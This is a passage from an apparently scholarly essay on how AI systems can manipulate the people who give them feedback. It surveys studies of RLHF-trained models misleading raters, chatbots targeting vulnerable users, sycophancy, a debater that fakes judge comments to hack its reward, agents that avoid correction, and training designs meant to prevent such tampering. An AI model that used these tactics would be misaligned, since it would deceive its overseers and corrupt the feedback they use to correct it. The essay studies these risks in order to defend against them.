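Concealment also suggests an experiment, which is to tell the overseer how the influence works and why the system uses it, and see whether it still affects her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a similar idea from Alan Strudler, who thinks it is enough for manipulation that a chain of events changes someone's behaviour only because she is unaware of the chain. For approvals, one can calculate how much of an influence survives:

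share surviving = (approval rate after disclosure − approval rate without the influence) / (approval rate before disclosure − approval rate without the influence)

Suppose reviewers like Mara approve 50 of 100 patches when they see only the code. These figures are invented:

| Influence added | Approvals before disclosure | Approvals after disclosure | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the reviewer can check | 70 | 68 | 90% |
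| The four best of twelve speed tests | 70 | 54 | 20% |
| A compliment | 60 | 45 | −50% |

For the speed tests, the disclosure might read, "The assistant ran twelve tests and is showing you its four best results, because reviewers then approve more patches." This would remove most of the effect, which depended on reviewers not knowing about the other eight results. The compliment would also backfire once reviewers knew its purpose.

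This differs from asking whether the influencer would be *willing* to disclose. Developers could train the assistant to admit, after every compliment, that it was trying to win approval. If the compliments still worked, the admission would not have protected anyone's judgment. By contrast, the friends who posted the calorie articles hid their plan, but even if the woman had found out about it, the articles would still have given her a reason not to drink.

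Whether a verdict survives disclosure is a better guide to whether the sensor is working than whether the influencer is willing to disclose, because survival shows what the verdict depends on, while willingness shows how honest the influencer is. The survival test also suits trained systems. The assistant may not know why it compliments reviewers, but its developers can measure how compliments affect approval rates and tell the reviewers themselves.

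An influence can still work, and still be harmful, after it has been disclosed. Zaire's advertisements affect her even though she fully understands them. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed his investigation but still convicts 30 innocent people for every 100 defendants.

Failing the test is not conclusive either, because Mara may start to distrust even the assistant's sound explanations once she learns that it earns reward for her approvals. Developers can partly correct for this by giving the same information to reviewers who see only the code and measuring how much their approvals fall.

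For preferences, the timing of the disclosure matters again, because an argument that has already changed Mara's standards also changes how she judges the disclosure. Telling her beforehand that the assistant is about to argue for speed, and why, would be more informative.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence, whether open or hidden. Someone acts manipulatively if he

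- aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method, and
- disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Such a person would have chosen the method even if it had revealed no reasons at all. Klenk discusses a meditation app that sends reminders. The reminders are manipulative by his definition if the designers would have sent them to increase use of the app even if they gave users no reason to meditate. An influencer who cares whether the reasons exist can still manipulate. A parent may know that a child has good reasons to go to bed and still use whatever gets the child there fastest. Klenk accepts that this is manipulation and suspects that it is often permissible.

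On Noggle's account, a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs or emotions away from their ideal settings. *Interpersonal Manipulation* treats such faults as mere side effects and focuses on the manipulator's reasons for choosing a particular means of influence. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead someone away from it, whereas an indifferent influencer says whatever works, which may well be true. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk gives the example of people who share fake news to show which group they belong to, and who needn't want anyone to believe a falsehood. He now uses the term "indifference" instead of "carelessness", which made readers think of lazy people, because a manipulator may plan very carefully.

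This description fits a system trained on approval unusually well, because the training data record that a reviewer approved but not why. If a compliment raises the score slightly more than a clear explanation does, training favours the compliment, even if nobody wants reviewers to make mistakes. Klenk observes that wherever people reward effective influence, there is an incentive to abandon rational persuasion for something that works better. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* similarly warns that generative AI increases the risk of *unwitting* manipulation by people who have no bad intentions.

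Klenk's account may be too broad, since it also covers a lesson in trace reading that training favoured only because it led to more approvals. Klenk accepts that his definition covers a lot, including many ordinary sales, and says that not everything manipulative is wrong. This answer is consistent, but an employer can't use the definition to find out whether the lesson has damaged Mara's judgment.

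One can narrow the account by asking whether training would have favoured a message that gave no reasons for approving a patch. That depends partly on the reviewers. If they check every claim before approving, empty messages do not make approval more likely, so training will favour messages that help them see what is good about the patch. If they get tired and stop checking, the same training will begin to favour compliments, even though the reward has not changed. A training process that is indifferent to whether messages give reasons is therefore a warning sign, because only the reviewers' vigilance keeps the assistant's influence honest.

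In 2021 Klenk also raised the possibility that machines cannot avoid manipulating people, since most AI systems could not grasp causes, let alone aim to reveal reasons. This is now a poor argument because language models can find the cause of a bug and explain it. But a model can have this ability without having been trained to aim at revealing reasons.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

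Definitions of manipulation by AI systems combine these features in different ways. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort them along four axes:

- **Incentives:** would influencing the person increase the system's reward in training?
- **Intent:** does the system behave as if it were reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective?
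- **Covertness:** how far is the person unaware of what the system is trying to change in her, and how?
- **Harm:** does the influence leave her worse off?

Each axis has problems. A badly trained system may never act on an incentive to manipulate, and an untrained one could, with very low probability, manipulate someone by chance. Covertness is hard to measure because people can be wrong about how a system affects them, and asking whether it changed them may prompt them to say yes. Assessing harm requires a judgment about which changes are bad. If all deliberate influence counted as manipulation, a program that orders maths exercises to help students learn more would be manipulative.

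Intent is supposed to separate accidents from systematic behaviour, and researchers have tried to define it without assuming that machines are conscious. According to Carroll and colleagues, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say roughly that a system intends an action if it takes that action, had alternatives, and expects none of them to be better, given its model of the world and its goals. Ashton, drawing on criminal law, says that a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.

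In the case of flattery, the assistant could have written a plain note, and it may be able to see Mara's verdict. It is harder to establish that it foresaw the compliment's effect and that approval is its goal. Carroll and colleagues point out that a language model's goals and picture of the world are often implicit, so researchers can't observe them directly. A system's concepts might also differ so much from people's that its planning would not look like planning to influence anyone.

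Kenton and colleagues' approach relies more on behaviour. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt if its actions affected the world in a different way. Suppose the assistant puts compliments in 30 of every 100 cover notes, and its developers tell it that the next reviewers will decide before they read the note. If the compliments drop to 3 in every 100, the assistant was evidently using them for their effect. If they continue, the developers could retrain it with reviewers who really do decide first. If the compliments disappear only after this retraining, the assistant was following a habit that training had sustained because it worked.

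### Manipulation that nobody intended

This second possibility raises a serious objection to any account based on intent, because training can produce manipulative behaviour that nobody wanted and no system represents as a goal. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, cite a simulated robot arm that researchers trained with human feedback to pick up a ball. It learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it seemed to have succeeded. The researchers didn't intend this, and the arm needed no concept of a person watching. If manipulation and deception require an intention to mislead, the arm neither manipulated nor deceived anyone.

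The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever makes users buy more. One could deny that it manipulates anyone, or say that it does so only in a looser sense, and could also blame designers who took too little care over what it might select. Some philosophers doubt that even human manipulation requires a conscious plan. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts seem to be a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this.

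A good reply to the objection is that systematic selection for an effect is enough. The assistant pays compliments *because* of their effect on earlier reviewers. Such selection explains the behaviour much as an intention would, and requiring it still excludes a compliment that the assistant produced at random. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* likewise focuses on non-accidental influence, and includes recommender systems and generative AI. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against manipulation than people ordinarily do. If he is right, intent could matter for blaming a person and still be unnecessary for judging a machine's output.

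But evidence of selection shows only that an influence was no accident. Training can also select a good lesson for its effect. Carroll and colleagues note that language models can also pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating human writing, such as novels. If the assistant copied its sales patter from old advertisements, approval training may have played no part, but Mara's verdict could suffer just as much. To tell whether her judgment has been damaged, her employer still needs to know what the influence did to it.

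### What the EU prohibits

Legislators have treated intent in different ways. Carroll and colleagues point out that market manipulation must be intentional under US law but not under UK law. The European Union's AI Act does some of each. In the wording that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, which Franklin and colleagues quote, it prohibits an AI system if all of these hold:

- it uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
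- these have the objective *or the effect* of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- someone therefore takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

The final Act, adopted in 2024, kept this structure. The word "purposefully" seems to require intention, but "or the effect" means nobody needs to have planned the distortion. The wording does not specify whose purpose counts when a system learned its techniques in training.

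Franklin and colleagues criticise the Parliament's text for leaving such terms undefined. They suggest using Carroll and colleagues' axes of incentives, intent and covertness to identify purposeful manipulation, and defining intent by the system's behaviour. A consistent pattern of influence that serves the system's objective could then count as purposeful, while a random lapse would not. They treat covertness only as a useful proxy, because some manipulation, like the guilt trip, is overt.

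"Subliminal" also has a narrow and a broad meaning. The narrow meaning covers only stimuli that people don't consciously perceive, such as an image that flashes past too quickly. The broad meaning, which Franklin and colleagues prefer, covers influence where people are unlikely to notice the attempt, how it works, or its effect on their decisions. This could apply to flattery, since Mara hears the compliment but may not realise that it has made her more lenient.

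They also want the law to protect preferences as well as behaviour, because a system that changes what people want now could cause harmful behaviour much later. This would bring the argument for speed in (h) closer to the law's scope. Their definition of an "informed decision" is less helpful because it is partly circular. It requires comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI system's influence, and the absence of manipulation, but the law identifies forbidden manipulation partly by whether it impairs informed decisions.

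The requirement of significant harm also limits how well the prohibition protects human feedback. If flattery leads Mara to approve a patch that allows a few more double sales, probably nobody suffers significant harm. But her approval still enters the training data and teaches the assistant to flatter.

### Mara's cases again

Considering the influencer changes how we assess several cases that seemed clear when only Mara's reasoning counted. The simplest is the lesson in trace reading (b). If someone secretly planned it to win later approvals, it is hidden influence, like the calorie articles. But Mara can still read traces after she learns about the plan, so most of the effect should survive disclosure. Her employer might reasonably object to the secrecy but keep her verdicts.

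A good aim doesn't make a bad method acceptable, as the exaggerated warning in (i) shows. The assistant may have wanted Mara to catch more faults, but the warning's effect depends on her not knowing that the danger is exaggerated. It also omits the real reason for care, which is that the locking code is risky. Training on approvals discourages such warnings, so developers who see many of them should look for another cause, such as a separate reward for faults that reviewers find.

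The selected benchmarks in (d) are harder to judge if the assistant means well. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey describes someone who argues for a conclusion he justifiably believes, but leaves out a true piece of evidence because he fears it will mislead his listener, who has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Suppose the assistant ran the other eight speed tests on a machine it believed was faulty, and left out the results so that Mara wouldn't take them seriously. The assistant is not indifferent to the truth, and Mara might accept its explanation if she heard it. But it could be wrong about the machine. Mara reviews its work to catch this kind of mistake, and the assistant has prevented her from catching it by deciding for her which evidence is misleading.

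The argument for speed in (h) might be sound, and Mara might follow every step. But if the assistant had written a slow, readable patch, it might have given her an equally sound argument for readability. Learning this wouldn't weaken the argument she heard, but it would show her that she has heard only the side that favours the patch in front of her, much as she saw only four of the twelve speed tests. She can then ask the assistant for its best case for readable code before she decides what she wants.

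## What experiments show: raters misled by training and helped by argument

Mara might ask an adviser for the best case against its own recommendation before choosing between fast and readable code. This is an old protection against one-sided advice. Researchers have tested it on people who judge AI systems' answers, and have also measured what happens to people's judgment when they hear only from a system rewarded in training for winning approval.

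### Wrong answers that raters approved

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small language models with rewards that stood in for people's judgments. One model answered questions about long stories from a reading test called QuALITY, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs.

The researchers then hired people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers about stories, with three minutes per answer and access to the story. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes per program and the option to run their own tests.

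The story model trained against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY stories, and the other from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programs, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval rate | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
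|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, ChatbotArena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approvals rose in all three setups, while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers with wrong answers.

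The 58.5% error rate is worse than chance. Roughly half the story answers were right, so a rater who approved every answer would have been wrong only about half the time. Raters in that setup had therefore probably become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as more willing to approve answers.

Before training, the story model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and raters found its invented statistics and selected quotations more convincing. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers relied on testing them instead. In one pair of faulty programs, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained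 model's programs than on the others, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes.

Researchers disagree about how much this shows about ordinary RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), which inspected the code and re-ran part of the experiment, reports that the training software cut each story off after a few hundred words. In 86–88% of examples, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story. The model being trained therefore usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and its reward could depend only on how good its argument sounded.

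The critics restored the full stories, switched to a newer base model and let it reason step by step. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the restored text but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The programming task had a milder version of the same problem, because the software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. It also limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code.

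According to ICLR Blogposts, the original researchers defended the limited information as realistic, since human raters often can't check everything either. That is true of many raters, but the 2024 paper presented its setup as standard practice and didn't mention that information had been cut. The critics re-ran only the ChatbotArena setup, not the human study, and the people in the original experiment did approve more wrong answers. The experiment is good evidence that training can teach a model to fool people when neither the model nor the reward has access to the truth, but weak evidence about how often RLHF does this when developers supply the relevant documents.

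### When users supply the reward

Paid raters usually judge a model that knows nothing about them. A chatbot's users tell it a great deal about themselves, and some then click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on such clicks, using other language models to play the users. They built four kinds of conversation:

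| Conversation | What the simulated user rewards | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | Encouraged the wish |
| Booking a ticket | A successful booking, though the booking tool fails out of sight | Claimed success, or talked the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | Left out the risks |
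| Politics | Agreement | Agreed with even extreme views |

The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and behaved well in most of these conversations, but the harmful behaviour appeared after only a few rounds of training. Similar behaviour emerged in models from another family with up to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only a minority of users, the vulnerable ones, still rewarded the model for encouraging harmful wishes. Each conversation began with some background on the user, which for vulnerable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful wishes in those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned this when the background didn't mention gullibility, as long as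 something in it distinguished the two groups.

This kind of targeting is hard to notice. Someone who read 20 of these conversations at random would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no vulnerable user. Likewise, an assistant that knows which engineer will review its patch could flatter only the one reviewer who responds to flattery, and the team's average error rate would hardly change.

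Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public safety tests. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings but backfired in the booking conversations, where the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead asked users whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

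The false claim is much like the hidden error log in (g), since the user couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. When the researchers filtered out this deception, they pushed the model towards changing what the user wanted. This influence is harder for a filter to detect, because asking about the weather is often a reasonable part of giving advice.

The researchers also let a trained model reason privately before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had not involved such reasoning. We can't assume these justifications show why the model acted, but a test for manipulation that looked for openly bad motives would have missed most of these cases.

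All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that their setup for the advice conversations was unrealistic. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because the result requires only a small minority of users to reward harmful answers. Their argument is plausible, but the simulation also made vulnerable users easy to identify and perfectly consistent in what they rewarded.

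An update to OpenAI's ChatGPT showed a milder form of the problem with real users. OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

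Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured flattery. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update because the users' reactions were positive.

The trial with users was a poor check on this fault, because if flattery makes people click thumbs-up during training, it will probably make similar people like the model in a trial. The expert testers provided a different kind of check, and they did notice something. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up reward from the other changes, so we can't tell from this episode how large that effect was.

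### A bias that no rater wanted

In the experiments by Hahm and colleagues, a model's better answers tended to contain the word "AI", and training went wrong even though the raters judged well. The researchers repeated the procedure with nine more serious biases, including sexist claims, promotion of Coca-Cola and a tendency to protect the model's own existence. Each time, they generated several answers to a prompt, scored them with the reward model and kept the highest-scoring one. Each bias became more common as they generated more answers per prompt.

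Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the share of biased answers because bias was linked to quality. The share rose from 11% to 33% when biased answers were only slightly better than the others, but did not rise when both groups were about equally good.

Two further experiments help to decide whether this is tampering if nobody has persuaded the raters of anything. In the first, Hahm and colleagues replaced their own reward model with four independent ones that gave slightly lower scores to answers containing the word "AI" than to otherwise similar answers without it. The word still became more common among the chosen answers, because those answers were better in other ways. On the working definition, this isn't tampering, because the scores tracked quality as intended and the bias was a side effect.

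The other experiment used the preference data to train two fresh models, in which the bias had no link to quality. The share of answers containing the word rose from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other. The preference data, which the first model's outputs had skewed, were enough to spread the bias. This does fit the definition of tampering, with the damage in the record of the raters' judgments and not in their minds.

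Giving Mara better training or more time wouldn't help with such a record, since she would still prefer the better patch. Her employer would need to show her patches of similar quality that differ in the suspect feature. Hahm and colleagues tried repairing the reward model instead, but the methods that reduced the bias also lost much of the improvement in quality.

### Hearing the other side

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for different answers and criticize each other's arguments, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, picks the winner. The proposal relies on false claims being harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge can ask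 it questions. Mara's situation is a consultancy, because she hears only from the assistant that wrote the patch.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed early results. In 2022, short debates did not make people more accurate about QuALITY stories. In 2023 and 2024, debates helped when the debaters could read the story and the judge could not. But another 2024 study, by Zachary Kenton and others, found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, AI judges often did as well by answering the question directly.

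Later experiments tested whether debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. In a separate study, Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again. In the debates, two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words.

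| Judges | Accuracy before and after one advocate | Accuracy before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, people with mainstream beliefs | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, debate also helped people who began as sceptics, who went from 62% to 69%. This matters because a method that merely moved everyone towards the mainstream view would have helped sceptics and done little for the others.

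The second experiment involved 507 people across all its conditions, but its 16-point gain is less impressive than it looks. Judges in the debate condition started below 50% accuracy, so guessing at random would have raised their score by almost nine points. After the debate, they were less than eight points above chance. The single advocate's failure is easier to interpret. Carro and colleagues had it argue for each answer in separate sessions, so it was right half the time. If it was about equally persuasive either way, people would have lost in the dishonest sessions whatever they gained in the honest ones.

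Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues counted judges' votes in groups, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the case after the debate did not improve their accuracy further.

AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. In the same series of experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which also uses AI judges, compares debate with a single advocate and with no argument. Debate helped there only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

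### Persuasive skill with and without an opponent

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues held debates about the QuALITY stories and found that making both debaters more persuasive made their judges more accurate. Wen and colleagues used the same stories, and built one of their reward models from human judgments collected in Khan's work, but their training made raters less accurate. In Khan's experiment an opponent answered each argument, and according to ICLR Blogposts the judges could check what they read against several sources of information. Wen's model faced no opponent, and its reward model couldn't check anything.

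When both debaters become more skilled, raters can be more likely to reach the right answer, because the honest debater has more evidence to use. It can quote the passage that settles the question, while its opponent has to explain that passage away. If only one debater becomes more skilled, there is no reason to expect the same result.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when only one side of a debate uses rhetorical tricks. They wrote 68 debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Neither side could invent facts. In most of the debates, one side padded its case, used impressive jargon, used fallacies or relied on a first impression. Each of 369 people read one debate and said who they thought the culprit was.

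The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards whichever side used them, but there were too few participants to establish the effect of any single trick. Of the manipulated debates, the researchers had kept only those that swayed at least one of six AI judges. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side using a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

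"Compromised" is too strong a word for this result. The experiment shows that an opponent doesn't cancel every trick, but it had no single-advocate condition, so it can't show whether the tricks would have done more damage without an opponent. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order looks like a larger problem than the tricks, though the difference may partly reflect which mysteries were easier, because the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two.

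These debaters followed instructions, whereas Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied what debaters learn when they train to win. Their judge was a weaker AI model, so the results apply to people only by analogy. A single model played both debaters, solving a mathematics problem as "Alice" and criticising the solution as "Bob". If Alice received a reward of r from the judge, Bob received 1 − r. The researchers knew the correct answers but didn't use them in this training.

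Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained them. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge remained about as good at recognising correct solutions, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only about two points higher than without Bob, 74.7% against 72.6%. It is more useful that accuracy didn't collapse afterwards, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

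Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for defeating Alice, and by the end of training he rarely conceded. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge tended to believe longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited his critiques to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run. They think that without a restriction of this kind, critics will usually learn to exploit the judge. When they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations, and letting Alice reply helped the judge recover.

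These results are also relevant to written critiques, which developers could give to human raters without running a full debate. A critique can show Mara a real fault or persuade her to reject a sound patch. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on such aids had not tested them on errors that people find hard to spot.

### What separates damage from help

Opposition has the most direct support from experiments with people. In both studies of prior beliefs, judges became more accurate after hearing two AI debaters, but not after hearing one. This suggests that Mara could add a second assistant rewarded for finding faults in the first one's patches. The word limits and rhetorical tricks show that the contest must also be fair, since an assistant that can overwhelm its opponent with text has much the same advantage as one with no opponent.

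Judges also need evidence that they can check in the time they have. Training had taught a model to sound right, but once the stories were restored, it taught the model to be right. Liu and colleagues report that, among the people who judged the detective stories, those who cited physical evidence for their verdict were correct 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This is only a correlation, and careful people may look at physical evidence more often. Access to the evidence is not enough if judges lack the time to use it. The raters whom Wen and colleagues studied could consult the full story, but few people can read several thousand words in three minutes, let alone check an argument against them.

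The third difference is what the reward depended on. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled raters far less often. The raters were equally skilled in both cases, but only training on approval rewarded answers that exploited their weaknesses. OpenAI's account of its main reward signal holding flattery in check also fits this pattern.

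However, a reward that depends only on the judge's verdict can still work. Alice and Bob were rewarded this way, apart from penalties for length and format. It worked because each lost whatever the other gained, so Bob was rewarded for exposing Alice's tricks. With a single assistant, as in Mara's case, nobody is rewarded for pointing out that a compliment has replaced an argument.

No experiment has varied all three conditions with the same human judges, so it isn't clear how much one condition can make up for the lack of another. An opposing assistant may add little if Mara already has a good set of tests, and if she can't check either side, hearing from two confident assistants may leave her no better informed than hearing from one.

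Nearly all of this evidence also concerns questions with a known answer, so it doesn't cover choices like Mara's between fast and readable code. Kenton and colleagues warn that without a known answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

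## Turning the distinction into a training criterion

Even if Mara's employer gave her a second assistant and better tests, he would still have to decide what to reward the first assistant for in training. Some training designs are meant to ensure that a system gains nothing by changing its overseer. Others assume the system will change the overseer, and they reward only certain changes. Each design implies a definition of tampering, and each misclassifies some of the nine cases.

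### Judging the future by today's reward

A system that plans ahead can score every future it considers with its current reward function, even if that function would later change. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. Suppose the assistant plans with a reward model fitted to Mara's verdicts up to today. Lowering her standards would make next month's reward model more generous, but that would not raise the plan's score under today's model. Under this design, tampering means any change to the future judge.

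Whether a system has a reason to avoid correction depends on how it expects its later self to behave. If it expects to follow a later reward function, it has a reason to prevent changes to that function. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, such an agent avoids the user who would correct it and delivers rocks. An agent that plans as though its present function will guide all its actions has no reason to seek or avoid correction, so it doesn't avoid the user and ends up delivering the diamond. An assistant of the first kind might withhold the lesson in trace reading (b), because sharper verdicts from Mara would produce a stricter reward model.

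Freezing the judge doesn't help if she was already easy to fool. If Mara's past approvals favoured compliments, today's reward model favours them too. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, describes a related problem in a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system plans in this same way, and people judge the camera footage it predicts. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the footage still looks fine, so the judges approve even though nobody has altered them.

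### Inferring a fixed target

An assistant could instead treat Mara's verdicts as evidence about a target that it cannot change. Its only reason to influence her verdicts would then be to make them more informative. This applies the accuracy account of tampering, but it works only if the assistant correctly understands how her verdicts come about.

In the earlier example, half of all patches are sound, and Mara approves 80% of sound patches and 20% of faulty ones, or 95% and 50% after flattery. Her approval therefore raises the chance that a patch is sound to 80% without flattery, but only to 66% with it. An assistant that knows this loses information by flattering her. An assistant whose model of Mara leaves out flattery will put the chance at 80% in both cases. It has no reason to start flattering her, since it thinks flattery has no effect, but if it picked up the habit from human writing,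 it has no reason to stop either.

The assistant can't correct its model of how feedback depends on the target from the feedback alone, because it never observes the target. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers therefore have to specify this relationship. Designers usually assume that people choose roughly rationally, which is a poor description of someone the system has manipulated. A system can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a sound correction because it wrongly considers the overseer unreliable.

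Even a perfect model of Mara would not settle every case. The exaggerated warning (i) makes her verdicts on faults more informative, so this design permits it. The argument for speed (h) is awkward if the design assumes that her preference is fixed, because the assistant then has to treat her change of mind as either an error or new evidence about what she always wanted.

### What she would have said otherwise

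Designers can avoid modelling the overseer's reasoning in such detail by having the system optimise for the feedback she would have given if it had followed some harmless policy. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the harmless policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent works out that the user would then have rewarded diamonds, so it collects them.

The system can learn from experience how its behaviour affects feedback, if people respond the same way in the real and imagined cases. Tampering now means anything that moves the feedback away from what it would have been under the harmless policy, which the designers have to choose.

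Suppose they choose silence, so that the assistant submits its code without a note. Mara would have overlooked the failing test in (a) and approved the patch. When the assistant points out the test and she rejects the patch, it must still go by the approval she would have given. For the same reason, it ignores what she learned from the lesson (b) and the clarification (c). Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the general drawback that the system may ignore a real update that nobody would have made under the harmless policy.

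A more generous policy would send a plain note with all twelve speed tests and both meanings of "fast". This fixes the three cases, but only because the designers have already decided which explanations are harmless. The employer could approximate the design by sending some patches to reviewers in this standard form and training only on those verdicts. The assistant's own notes would then never affect its reward, so training would not make them manipulative, but it would not teach the assistant to write clear ones.

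### Feedback on an act the system didn't take

Uesato and colleagues' *decoupled approval* separates the action the system takes from the action the overseer scores. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other, and only her answer affects training. An action that puts her in a generous mood raises the score of whichever action she is judging, so training doesn't specifically reinforce the action that influenced her.

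Suppose the assistant greets Mara plainly on half of mornings and with compliments on the other half. On reflection she would give the plain greeting six points and the compliments five, because the compliments waste her time. But compliments also put her in a good mood, which adds three points to any score she gives that day. If she scores the greeting she has just received, compliments win by eight to six. If she instead scores a description of a greeting chosen independently of the one she received, her good mood adds an average of 1.5 points to both, and the plain greeting wins by 7.5 to 6.5.

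The proof rests on the same cancellation. Write the observed score as

observed score = real approval of the action in question + shift caused by the action taken

If the shift is the same for every question the overseer might be answering, it does not affect the expected change to the policy.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in the simulator with movable blocks, on a task where an agent collects small apples and then unlocks a door to a large one:

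| Agent | Runs with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of each action, not decoupled | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on feedback it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term reward with approval of the next action. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that could not alter its feedback. The approval signal came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment tests an excellent overseer whose only flaw is failing to notice tampering.

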